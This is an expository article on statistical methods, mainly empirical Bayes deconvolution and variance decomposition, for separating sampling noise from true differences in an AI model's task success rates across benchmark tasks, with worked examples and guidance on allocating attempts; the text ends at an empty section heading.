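# Separating sampling noise from true variation in task success rates in AI evaluations: empirical Bayes deconvolution

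## Why observed success rates vary more than true ones

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, scores a model on a set of tasks, such as programming problems, exam questions, or jobs for an agent that can use software tools. The same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, because language models pick their words partly at random and an agent's environment can also change between runs. Evaluators therefore often run the model several times per task and record the fraction of successes. With only a few runs, that fraction is a noisy estimate of the model's true success probability, and the noise makes tasks look more different from one another than they are. Empirical Bayes deconvolution is a family of statistical methods that use the known form of the noise to estimate the distribution of true success probabilities from the observed fractions.

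Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on every task in a benchmark, and an evaluator runs it four times on each. Of the 16 equally likely patterns of success and failure, one has no successes, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four. On 200 tasks, the evaluator should expect 12 or 13 tasks at 0%, 50 at 25%, 75 at 50%, 50 at 75% and 12 or 13 at 100%. The observed success rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The evaluator could mistake this spread for a mix of easy and hard tasks, even though every task is equally hard for the model.

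An *attempt* is one run of the model on one task, scored as success or failure; n is the number of attempts per task and N is the number of tasks. The *true success rate* of a task, p, is the probability that the model succeeds on it in one attempt under the stated test conditions. The *observed rate* is successes divided by attempts. The *task distribution*, G, is the distribution of true success rates across tasks, and the *true spread* is the variance or standard deviation of G. In the example, n is 4, N is 200, and G has all its weight on 0.5, so the true spread is zero.

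A true success rate depends on both the task and the model. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example with two tasks. An evaluator selects them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent solves them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. G, the distribution of true success rates, then has weight 0.75 on 0.2 and 0.25 on 0.8, so its mean is 0.35. A different agent or mix of tasks can change G.

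### What an evaluator wants the spread for

A model can score 50% by always solving half of the tasks and never solving the rest. Retrying then changes nothing, and it is more useful to learn which tasks the model can solve. A model that solves every task half the time also scores 50%. Four tries will then yield at least one success on 94% of tasks, but users have to check the result on every task.

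METR is an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. Its headline number for an agent is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. This could mean that the agent always succeeds on half of such tasks, or that it succeeds in half of its attempts at each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the answer is "somewhere in between". On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR launches six runs per task, so "always" presumably means six out of six. A task with a true success rate of 0.9 produces six successes in six runs more than half the time, so some of the tasks in the first third probably have true success rates below 1.

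Current models with nearly equal scores also differ in this way. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests agents on 250 software-security repair tasks, with four attempts at each. The top four agents' average success rates are within three points of one another, but the share of tasks they solve at least once ranges from 72.8% to 79.2%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed outcomes on 44, while Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all four on 132 and had mixed outcomes on 66. These are counts of observed outcomes, and a task with four successes out of four may have a true success rate below 1.

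### The two-stage model and the law of total variance

The standard model of such data has two stages. Picking a task at random picks a true success rate p from G. The n attempts on that task then succeed independently, each with probability p, so the number of successes X follows a binomial distribution:

$$p \sim G, \qquad X \mid p \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p).$$

Write μ for the mean of G. For a randomly picked task, the gap between the observed rate and μ is luck plus a real difference:

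$$\frac{X}{n} - \mu = \left(\frac{X}{n} - p\right) + (p - \mu).$$

Now square both sides and average over tasks and attempts. The cross term drops out, because at any fixed p the luck averages to zero. The square of the second bracket averages to the true spread. As for the first bracket, a single attempt at fixed p has variance p(1−p), n independent attempts add up to n times that, and dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n. Hence

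$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{X}{n}\right) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{n}.$$

This is the law of total variance applied to the observed rate. The average E[p(1−p)] is the *within-task variance*. In the even-chance example, the true spread is 0 and the within-task variance is 0.25, so the observed rates have variance 0.25/4 = 0.0625 and standard deviation 0.25.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out a less extreme case, in which true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the true rates is then 1/12, and the average within-task variance for a single attempt is 1/6. With four attempts per task, the observed rates have variance 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, so their standard deviation is 0.35, compared with 0.29 for the true rates. The five possible success counts are also equally likely, so a fifth of the tasks show no successes and another fifth show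 only successes, though hardly any task in this population is close to impossible or close to certain.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two terms data variance and prediction variance, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) calls them between-prompt and within-prompt variance. *Beyond the Singular* also rewrites the within-task variance as μ(1−μ) − Var(p), using E[p(1−p)] = μ − E[p²]. At a given mean, the more true success rates differ between tasks, the less noise a typical attempt has. With one attempt per task, the two terms add up to μ(1−μ) whatever G looks like, so separating them takes at least two attempts per task.

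It is easy to mistake the variance of observed rates, on the left of the formula, for the variance of true rates, the first term on the right. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs each, the between-task component makes up 85–92% of total variance. But the paper defines that component as the variance of the tasks' mean scores, which still includes a third of the within-task variance because each mean covers three runs. If the total is the sum of the paper's two components, removing that noise lowers the share to roughly 82–91%. The error is small here because the tasks differ a lot. In the even-chance example, where the true spread is zero, the same error would give a standard deviation of 0.25.

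### Noise whose size depends on the hidden rate

In the textbook case of measurement error, a reading is the true value plus an error whose typical size is constant. A kitchen scale, for example, might be off by about five grams whether it is weighing a spoon of salt or a bag of flour. An analyst who knows the error variance can subtract it from the variance of the readings to estimate how much the true values vary.

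The size of binomial noise depends on the true success rate p. With four attempts, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 0.25 for a task with p = 0.5, 0.15 for p = 0.9, 0.05 for p = 0.99, and zero for p = 0 or p = 1. The noise is also lopsided near the ends. A task with p = 0.95 can come out at most 0.05 too high, but it can come out 0.2 or 0.45 too low. The amount of noise in a data set therefore depends on G, which is unknown. However, the analyst doesn't need a separate experiment to measure the noise for a given p, because n and p determine it completely if attempts behave like independent draws. That assumption concerns the test set-up and can be tested.

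Sampling noise vanishes when a task's true success rate is 0 or 1, but a task with an observed rate of 0 or 1 may have a true rate in between. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified agents then solved seven of those 83 at least once. The paper does not count this as a gain, because a task that an agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Milletarì and Kundu point out that putting an observed rate of 0 or 1 into the usual binomial formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, even though these are the tasks where the analyst has most reason to doubt the number.

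### Empirical Bayes and deconvolution

Suppose an analyst knew G. For a task with no successes in four attempts, Bayes' rule would weigh each possible p by how common it is in G and by how probable it makes a count of zero. That gives a better estimate than the bare 0%. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis G is the *prior*, and the analyst supplies it from judgement or earlier knowledge. Empirical Bayes estimates it from the data in hand, which is possible when the data contain many similar cases. No single task reveals much about G, but the share of tasks with x successes is, apart from sampling error, an average of binomial probabilities over G:

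$$P(X = x) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}\, dG(p).$$

The analyst can therefore discard any candidate G that predicts the wrong shares. Solving this relation for G is the deconvolution. (The word comes from the additive case, where noise blurs, or convolves, a distribution by the same amount everywhere.)

Herbert Robbins introduced compound decision theory, a close relative of empirical Bayes, in 1950 (Zhang 2003, *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*). The name "empirical Bayes" comes from his 1956 paper, *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. Robbins considered an estimation problem that recurs many times, with a known noise distribution and a fixed but unknown G, and asked whether the accumulated observations could be used in place of knowing G. For binomial counts, he found an estimator that, after enough cases, does about as well with n attempts per case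 as someone who knew G would do with n − 1. He left open the problem of recovering G itself, which he said "awaits a satisfactory solution".

Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service, needed that solution. An examinee taking a short test is like a task with a few attempts, and the number of right answers is a noisy measure of a "true score". Lord's *A Strong True-Score Theory, with Applications* (1965) assumed a four-parameter family of curves for the true scores. Lord dropped that assumption in *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (An Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)* (1967) and faced the subject's central difficulty. Many different distributions of true scores typically fit the same observed scores, and solving for one directly gives nonsense. On a 15-item test with 3,135 examinees and a smooth histogram of observed scores, the exact solution oscillated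 so widely that the histogram, drawn on the same scale, would have been indistinguishable from the axis. Such solutions usually also contain negative frequencies. Lord therefore looked for smooth solutions, arguing that any two of them would be close to each other.

The method's present name comes from *Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates* (Efron, 2016). Efron acknowledged that estimates which assume nothing about the shape of G improve very slowly as data accumulate, but showed that a flexible family of curves for G can give useful answers in samples of moderate size. A simulation in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) shows how much accuracy there is to gain. It has 1,500 hidden values in two clusters, each measured once with normal noise of variance 1. Using each measurement as the estimate of its hidden value gives a mean squared error of 1. Knowing the distribution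 of the hidden values, though not which value belongs to which measurement, reduces the error to 0.563. Estimating that distribution from the same 1,500 measurements gives 0.571. With 150 measurements, closer to the size of many benchmarks, the error is about 0.64, still a large reduction.

Adding more tasks does not remove the error that comes from using observed rates in place of true ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) treats tasks as coins with unknown biases, each tossed a few times. It shows that the histogram of observed rates has an error of order 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses per coin, however large the number of coins N becomes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates the distribution of true rates in AI evaluations by fitting mixtures of beta distributions (flexible curves on the range from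 0 to 1) to a few attempts per task. It checks the results against 80 recorded attempts per task, for 104 combinations of model and benchmark.

### The tasks in hand and the population behind them

"The distribution of true success rates" can mean the actual rates of the N tasks in the benchmark or the distribution G from which those tasks were sampled. Efron uses separate symbols for the two, and the first approaches the second as N grows. At a few hundred tasks the distinction still matters, mostly for the error bars. Enough attempts on every task would determine the rates of the benchmark's tasks but leave G uncertain, because another 200 tasks from the same source would have somewhat different rates.

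Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and obtained a mean success rate of 0.4825. The standard error of this mean is 0.020 as an estimate for those 20 tasks, but 0.073 as an estimate for the population the tasks came from. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025, which is far too small for the population and keeps shrinking as attempts are added.

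The right target depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Wang argues that most evaluations are about an underlying ability, and that the specific questions are the proper target only in special cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Miller likewise treats questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". This assumption is convenient but untrue for many benchmarks, because their builders choose tasks deliberately, often in related groups. More attempts at each task won't make an unrepresentative set of tasks representative. An evaluator who only wants to know how a model behaves on this benchmark doesn't need the assumption.

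### An invented data set

The first row below gives invented counts for 200 tasks with four attempts each. The other two rows give the counts expected at the two extremes for the same average success rate, 0.525 (420 successes in 800 attempts).

| Successes out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Standard deviation of observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 60 | 24 | 20 | 28 | 68 | 0.42 |
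| Every task has p = 0.525 | 10 | 45 | 75 | 55 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Every task has p = 0 or p = 1 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 105 | 0.50 |

If all 200 tasks had the same true success rate, the model would almost never succeed on all four attempts at 68 of them and fail all four at another 60, so the true rates must differ. They can't all be 0 or 1 either, because the other 72 tasks had mixed outcomes. Those tasks are 36% of the total, a larger share than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 had on *CWE-bench* and about the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 92 of 250. The 128 tasks without mixed outcomes are harder to interpret. A task with a true success rate of 0.9 gets four out of four 66% of the time, so the 68 perfect scores could include many tasks that the model sometimes fails.

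## Choosing how many attempts and tasks to run

An evaluator with money for 800 attempts can run 800 tasks once each, 200 tasks four times or 50 tasks sixteen times. With n attempts per task, an analyst can estimate G, the distribution of true success rates, only from the shares of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n successes. Running more tasks makes those shares more precise, while running more attempts per task changes which features of G they depend on. Lee and Kennedy (2026) therefore explain in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters* that the number of attempts determines which features can be recovered, and the number of tasks determines how accurately.

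### The first n moments and nothing else

These features are the moments of G. The kth moment is the average of p^k over tasks, which is also the chance that k attempts at a randomly picked task all succeed. The first moment is the mean success rate. The second moment minus the square of the first is the variance of the true success rates. The third helps show how lopsided G is, and higher moments describe finer details of its shape.

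Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, estimate the kth moment from N tasks by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{X_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where X_i is the number of successes on task i. To see why this works, pick any k of the n attempts at a task. They all succeed with probability p^k. There are C(n,k) ways to pick them, and C(X,k) of those picks contain only successes, so the fraction of all-success picks is right on average for p^k. Averaging over tasks then gives the moment.

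In the invented data set, a task with three successes in four attempts contributes 1/2 to the estimate of the second moment, because both attempts succeed in three of its six pairs. A task with two successes contributes 1/6 and a task with four contributes 1. The estimated second moment is therefore (20/6 + 28/2 + 68)/200 = 0.427. The estimates of the first, third and fourth moments are 0.525, 0.375 and 0.34.

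Four attempts contain no set of five, so the formula can't give a fifth moment, and no other formula can either. The binomial probability of x successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n, so its average over G depends only on the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. With two attempts, for example, the chance of two successes is E[p²], the chance of exactly one is 2(E[p] − E[p²]), and the chance of none is the remainder. Two task distributions that share their first n moments therefore produce the same distribution of success counts, however many tasks the evaluator runs. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited tasks, at the given number of attempts each, would determine it. With n attempts per task, the first n moments are identified, as is anything that can be computed from them.

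Economists met the same limit in studies of hiring discrimination that send several fictitious applications to each job. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, treat each job as having one callback probability for applicants with distinctively white names and another for those with distinctively black names. They show that the probabilities of the callback counts are an invertible linear function of the moments, so each determines the other. To measure how much the gap between the two callback probabilities varies across jobs, a study must send each job at least two applications of each kind. An evaluator who wants to measure how much the gap between two models varies across tasks likewise needs at least two attempts per model on each task.

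One attempt per task identifies only the mean of the success rates across tasks, not their spread. This design is still common where runs are expensive. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, runs each model once, following the earlier benchmark OSWorld. It explains OSWorld's choice on the grounds that a run can cost thousands of dollars per model and that a score averaged over more than 300 tasks should vary little between runs. The second reason is reasonable for estimating the mean but doesn't apply to the spread. With 300 tasks and independent outcomes, the score's standard deviation from run to run is at most 2.9 percentage points.

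### Two populations that three attempts cannot separate

Two attempts per task are enough to identify the spread of true success rates, but not the full shape of their distribution. For example, two attempts cannot distinguish between two populations of tasks that both have a mean true rate of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.125. In the first, true rates follow a U-shaped beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, and 29% of tasks have true rates below 5% or above 95%. In the second, half of the tasks have a true rate of 0.146 and the other half have a true rate of 0.854, so there are no tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves.

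Both populations are symmetric, with mean 0.5 and variance 1/8. They also have the same third moment, because the first two moments of a symmetric distribution determine the third. With two attempts per task, each population gives no successes on 3/8 of tasks, one on 1/4 and two on 3/8. With three attempts, each gives zero, one, two and three successes on 5/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 5/16 of tasks. Running more tasks therefore can't distinguish the two populations at two or three attempts per task.

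The fourth attempt breaks the tie:

| Successes out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped curve | 0.273 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| Half at 0.146, half at 0.854 | 0.266 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.266 |

The differences are small because the fourth moments are close, at 0.273 and 0.266. A two-sided test at the 5% level that makes the best use of all five counts needs about 275 tasks for an 80% chance of telling these two populations apart. Many benchmarks have fewer tasks than that, and this is an easy case because the analyst knows both candidate populations in advance. So even when a moment is identified, its estimate can be too noisy to be useful.

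### How fast the best estimates improve

Researchers usually measure the error in an estimate of G by the *earth mover's distance* between the estimate and G. If each distribution is a pile of earth of total weight 1, spread along the line from 0 to 1, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is weight times distance moved. It also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. The two populations above are 0.13 apart, so turning one into the other means moving each task's true rate by 13 percentage points on average.

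Vinayak and colleagues give an example of why earth mover's distance suits this problem. Suppose every task has p = 0.5. One estimate puts every task at 0.45, and another puts half the tasks at 0 and half at 1. Their earth mover's distances from the truth are 0.05 and 0.5. Total variation distance is 1 for both estimates, because it only compares how much weight the distributions put on the same values.

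Tian and colleagues showed that matching moments improves on the histogram of observed rates, whose error stays of order 1/√n even with unlimited tasks. Their method looks for a distribution whose first n moments come as close as possible to the estimated ones, and with high probability its error is at most

$$\frac{\pi}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{3^n\, n \ln n}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

The first term comes from how closely polynomials can approximate other functions. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the largest possible difference between their averages of some function whose slope never exceeds 1. A polynomial of degree n can approximate any such function to within π/(2n). If two distributions share their first n moments, the polynomial has the same average under both, so the distance between them is at most π/n. The second term comes from errors in the estimated moments, which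 are multiplied by the polynomial's coefficients. Those coefficients can be as large as 3ⁿ. Running more tasks reduces only the second term.

With n attempts per task, no method can reduce the error below the order of 1/n by adding tasks. For every n, there are two distributions of success rates that share their first n moments but lie more than 1/(2n) apart. Because they share these moments, both produce the same distribution of success counts. If a fair coin decides which one generates the data, the counts therefore carry no information about the coin. Any estimate close to one distribution is far from the other, so the expected error is at least half the distance between them, which is more than 1/(4n). With four attempts per task, 1/(4n) is about 6 percentage points.

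This is a worst-case result. For any method of estimating G, the expected error exceeds 1/(4n) for at least one G, however large N is. Other distributions can be much easier to estimate. If two attempts at each task give two successes on a quarter of the tasks, one on half and none on a quarter, then p has a mean of 0.5 and zero spread. Every task must therefore have p = 0.5, so two attempts per task are enough to determine the whole distribution. Tian and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Norwegian records of dog litters. The first two moments of the chance that a puppy is male were 0.497 and 0.249, which implies almost no variation between litters. They also estimated the distribution of the chance of a late departure across 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each, using only six or ten records per flight. The result closely matched the distribution computed from all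 the records.

The moment method breaks down once n exceeds a multiple of log N, because the highest moments become too noisy to match. Vinayak and colleagues analysed nonparametric maximum likelihood, which picks a distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. Its error is of order 1/n while n is at most of order log N, and of order 1/√(n log N) for larger n. They also proved that no method can improve on the second rate by more than a constant factor. In that range, quadrupling the attempts only halves the error, as it does for observed rates, but the error of maximum likelihood is smaller by a factor of order √(log N).

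These results describe how errors grow and shrink, but they are poor guides to the size of the error on a particular benchmark. With 200 tasks, four attempts each and 95% confidence, the explicit version of the bound from Tian and colleagues is about 90, although two distributions between 0 and 1 can be at most 1 apart. The proof for the second range of the likelihood result covers n from roughly ln N to roughly N^(2/9). With all constants set to 1, that range is empty both for 200 tasks, where the lower and upper limits are 5.3 and 3, and for 10,000 tasks, where they are 9.2 and 8. Vinayak and colleagues conjecture that the range extends to about N^(2/3), which would be 34 for 200 tasks. An evaluator who wants an error bar for a particular design would do better to simulate it.

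All of these bounds allow G to be any distribution. Lee and Kennedy instead assume that G has a smooth density, and they measure the error in estimating that density at a given point away from 0 and 1. The smoothness s is roughly the number of derivatives the density has. For n up to log N, the best possible error is of order n^(−s), so smoother densities are easier to recover. Once n reaches about N^(2/(2s+1)), more attempts no longer improve the rate, because the error is already of the same order as if the analyst could see the true success rates. With s = 2 and 200 tasks, that point is near eight attempts, again ignoring constants. However, benchmarks often have a group of tasks that the model always fails or always solves, and a distribution with such a lump at 0 or 1 has no smooth density.

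### Spending the budget on the mean

If the goal is a model's mean success rate on tasks like these, the best number of attempts follows from prices. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the rule. Let V be the true spread (as a variance), W the within-task variance, c_T the cost of adding a task and c_A the cost of one attempt. A task may be expensive because somebody has to write it, check it and build a test for its answer. The mean over N tasks with n attempts each has variance (V + W/n)/N, and the whole evaluation costs B = N(c_T + n c_A). Using the second equation to replace N gives

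$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{B}\left(c_T V + c_A W + n\,c_A V + \frac{c_T W}{n}\right).$$

The first two terms in the bracket don't depend on n. The last two have a constant product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of attempts is therefore

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{W\,c_T}{V\,c_A}}.$$

For the median model in the coding benchmark that Zhou and colleagues studied, W is about a third of V. At a ratio of one third, R* is 5.8 if a task costs as much as 100 attempts. If a task costs as much as three attempts or fewer, R* is 1 or less, so each task should get a single attempt and the rest of the money should go to more tasks. R* increases with the within-task variance, W. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, W is twice V, and even a task that costs as much as ten attempts justifies four or five attempts.

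A small error in R* has little effect on the width of the confidence interval. In the same coding study, five attempts would be optimal if a task cost about 88 times as much as an attempt. If the true ratio were ten times higher, R* would be about 16, but staying at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If the ratio were a tenth as large, R* would be about 1.6, and five attempts would widen the interval by 9%. The formula is presented as illustrative. It assumes that all tasks cost the same and all attempts cost the same, which is only roughly true.

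The rule also requires V and W, and estimating them takes more than one attempt per task. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three attempts per task. They tested this by estimating the *intraclass correlation*, V/(V + W), on half of their problems and comparing it with the estimate from the other half. With two or three attempts in the pilot, the estimates typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11. With all five attempts, they still differed by 0.08, because the two halves contain different problems.

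When the goal is to measure performance only on the benchmark's own tasks, and all of them are run, differences between tasks add nothing to the error. The evaluator can then give some tasks more attempts than others. The optimal number of attempts at a task is proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is the task's success rate. This rule, known as Neyman allocation, gives a task with p = 0.5 about five times as many attempts as one with p = 0.99. Since p is unknown, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, first run a short pilot on every task and use the results to distribute the remaining attempts. In simulated evaluations based on 1,024 recorded responses per problem, their method reduced the variance of the score, compared with equal allocation, by 12.8% on average at a budget of eight attempts per task and by 33.6% at 64. Knowing each p exactly would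 have reduced it by about 60%.

An evaluator may also want to know how precise a score is without repeating every task. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, when only 1,100 runs are possible. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the same score as all five. But the evaluator can't know from single runs that they agree, so a valid confidence interval has to stay wide. The proposed design runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then uses the number of disagreements to bound the error. On recorded results from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, its intervals were narrower on average than those from sampling runs uniformly in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The 220 pairs also identify the true spread of success rates across tasks, provided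 the evaluator picks the repeated tasks at random rather than choosing the ones that look interesting.

### Spending it on the spread or the shape

R* minimises the variance of the estimated mean, which depends on G only through V and W. A design can minimise this variance even if it can't identify V. When R* rounds to 1, following it gives a good estimate of the mean but no estimate of the spread.

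For the spread, medical statistics offers a useful formula. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, deal with patients whom several raters assess, much as a model makes several attempts at a task. Writing I for the intraclass correlation, the variance of its estimate in large samples is approximately

$$\frac{2(1-I)^2\,[1+(n-1)I]^2}{N\,n\,(n-1)}.$$

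If the total number of attempts Nn is fixed, this is smallest at n = 1 + 1/I. The best number of attempts per task is therefore two or three when the intraclass correlation is 0.75, four when it is 1/3, and eleven when it is 0.1. These numbers are only a starting point, because the formula assumes normally distributed measurements and attempts are successes or failures. Still, they suggest that when tasks are fairly similar, two attempts per task can be a wasteful way to estimate the spread, even though they are enough to identify it.

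For the shape, Lee and Kennedy provide a way of comparing designs. They describe G as a sum of polynomial components, where the component of degree k depends on the first k moments. Relative to a task whose true rate is directly visible, a task with n attempts contributes the fraction

$$\lambda_{n,k} = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-j}{n+j+2}$$

to the estimate of component k. The fraction is zero when k exceeds n, as it must be. Adding up these fractions over all tasks gives an effective number of tasks for each component. This interpretation is exact when true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six ways of spending 800 attempts compare as follows:

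| Design | Degree 1 (mean) | Degree 2 (adds spread) | Degree 3 (adds lopsidedness) | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 tasks, 1 attempt | 267 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 tasks, 2 attempts | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 tasks, 4 attempts | 133 | 57 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 100 tasks, 8 attempts | 80 | 51 | 25 | 10 |
| 50 tasks, 16 attempts | 44 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| 150 tasks with 2, 50 with 10 | 117 | 44 | 16 | 8 |

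One attempt per task is best for estimating the mean, if new tasks cost nothing. Among these designs, four attempts per task is best for estimating the spread, which matches 1 + 1/I, since I = 1/3 for this distribution. But four attempts on each of 200 tasks give less information about the fourth component, the first on which the U-shaped and two-point populations differ, than observing the true success rates of two tasks directly would. Sixteen attempts on each of 50 tasks give as much information about it as 15 true rates would, but 50 tasks are a poor sample for most purposes. As a rough guide, the number of attempts per task must be large compared with k² to estimate a component of degree k well, so twice as much detail needs about four times as many attempts per task.

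In the compromise shown in the last row, the evaluator picks 50 of 200 tasks at random for ten attempts each and gives the others two. Compared with four attempts on every task, this multiplies the information about the fourth component by nearly five but reduces the information about the mean by 13% and about the spread by 23%. Concentrating attempts on some tasks gives more information about fine features but less about coarse ones. Lee and Kennedy find the same trade-off with 100,000 attempts on 2,000 tasks.

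Detecting rare successes takes the most attempts per task. A task with a true success rate of 1% has only a 4% chance of at least one success in four attempts, and it takes 299 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. In the invented data set, 60 tasks had no success in four attempts. Another 240 attempts on these tasks would produce no successes if the model could never solve any of them, and 2.4 on average if each had p = 0.01. An evaluator who cares about that difference, for instance because one success at a dangerous task would matter, should put most of the extra attempts on the unsolved tasks. Neyman allocation instead moves attempts away from tasks with p near 0.

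Letting early results decide where later attempts go can bias the estimates, because the moment formula requires n to be fixed in advance. Suppose every task has p = 0.5 and the evaluator makes up to two attempts, stopping at the first success. On average, half of the tasks score 1 out of 1, a quarter score 1 out of 2 and a quarter score 0 out of 2, so the average observed rate is 0.625 rather than 0.5. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by scoring the pilot and the later attempts separately, then combining the two scores with weights chosen before the evaluation starts. For rare successes, the simplest safeguard is to fix the number of extra attempts before the second round and to report that round's results separately, as results for the tasks that the model failed in the first round.

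## Estimating the variance of true success rates

The variance of the observed rates is the true spread plus the within-task variance divided by n. With at least two attempts per task, an analyst can estimate the within-task variance from how often attempts at the same task disagree, and then subtract the noise. The method assumes nothing about the shape of G. Write r_i for the observed rate of task i. The steps are:

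1. Compute s², the variance of the observed rates across tasks.
2. For each task, compute n/(n−1) × r_i(1−r_i). The average over tasks, Ŵ, estimates the within-task variance.
3. Subtract Ŵ/n from s². The result, V̂, estimates the true spread as a variance, and its square root estimates the standard deviation.
4. Divide V̂ by V̂ + Ŵ to estimate the intraclass correlation.

In the invented data set, the mean is 0.525 and s² is 0.176. Tasks with zero or four successes add nothing in step 2. The 52 tasks with one or three successes add 1/4 each and the 20 tasks with two add 1/3 each, so Ŵ = (52/4 + 20/3)/200 = 0.098. Dividing Ŵ by the four trials per task gives a sampling variance of 0.025, and subtracting this from s² gives an estimated variance of 0.151 for the true rates. Their standard deviation is about 0.389, compared with 0.419 for the observed rates, and the intraclass correlation is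 0.61.

Ŵ is half the fraction of pairs of attempts at the same task in which one attempt succeeds and the other fails. Each task has six pairs, and 236 of the 1,200 pairs contain one success and one failure. The intraclass correlation is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same randomly chosen task.

### Why the estimate is right on average

Take one task with true success rate p. Its observed rate r has mean p and variance p(1−p)/n, so the average of r² is p² + p(1−p)/n. Hence

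$$E[r(1-r)] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,p(1-p).$$

Multiplying by n/(n−1) gives p(1−p) exactly, whatever p is, so Ŵ is an unbiased estimate of the within-task variance W. The observed rates of different tasks are independent draws from one distribution with variance V + W/n, where V is the true spread. Their sample variance s² is an unbiased estimate of that variance if the analyst divides the sum of squares by N − 1. Therefore

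$$E[\hat V] = E[s^2] - \frac{E[\hat W]}{n} = V + \frac{W}{n} - \frac{W}{n} = V.$$

Dividing by N instead, as in the figures for the invented data, changes V̂ from 0.1519 to 0.1510. Wang tried corrections for the number of questions and found that they always increased the error. Dividing by N also makes V̂ equal to the estimated second moment, 0.427, minus the square of the mean.

Without the factor n/(n−1), step 2 underestimates the noise and leaves a fraction 1/n of it in the estimated spread, which is half of the noise with two attempts and a quarter with four. This makes little difference in the invented data, where the estimate would be 0.157 rather than 0.151. But if all 200 tasks had p = 0.5, the leftover noise would be 1/64 on average, so identical tasks would appear to vary with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. Running more tasks doesn't help, because every task contributes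 the same kind of error.

Wang measured the error that results from not subtracting the variance due to sampling noise. The test used five answers per question to estimate how much the gap between two models' success rates varied across questions, measured as a variance. About 1,000 recorded answers to each of 500 mathematics questions supplied the true value. Without the subtraction, the typical error was 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because the true gaps varied much less than the noise did.

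Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, also use s² as the between-task variance without subtracting sampling noise. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that calls for reasoning and tool use. The intraclass correlation fell as trials accumulated. For GPT-4o on the middle difficulty level, it went from 0.706 with two trials to 0.662 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean and conclude that the measure takes between 8 and 32 trials to settle. But the missing subtraction would produce almost the same fall. For that case, the predicted value at two trials, calculated from the 64-trial figures, is 0.709. For GPT-5 on the easiest level, it is 0.796, against a reported 0.797. Of the six combinations of model and level, only GPT-4o on the 26 hardest questions fits poorly (0.48 predicted,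 0.43 reported). With the subtraction, two trials already give the right between-task variance on average, though the estimates vary more than they would with more trials.

Some evaluators measure noise by running the whole benchmark several times and taking the variance of the overall scores. Multiplying that variance by N also estimates W, but very imprecisely. Wang simulated 100 questions with five coin-flip answers each and found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one computed from question-level results.

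### Intervals, negative estimates and unequal attempts

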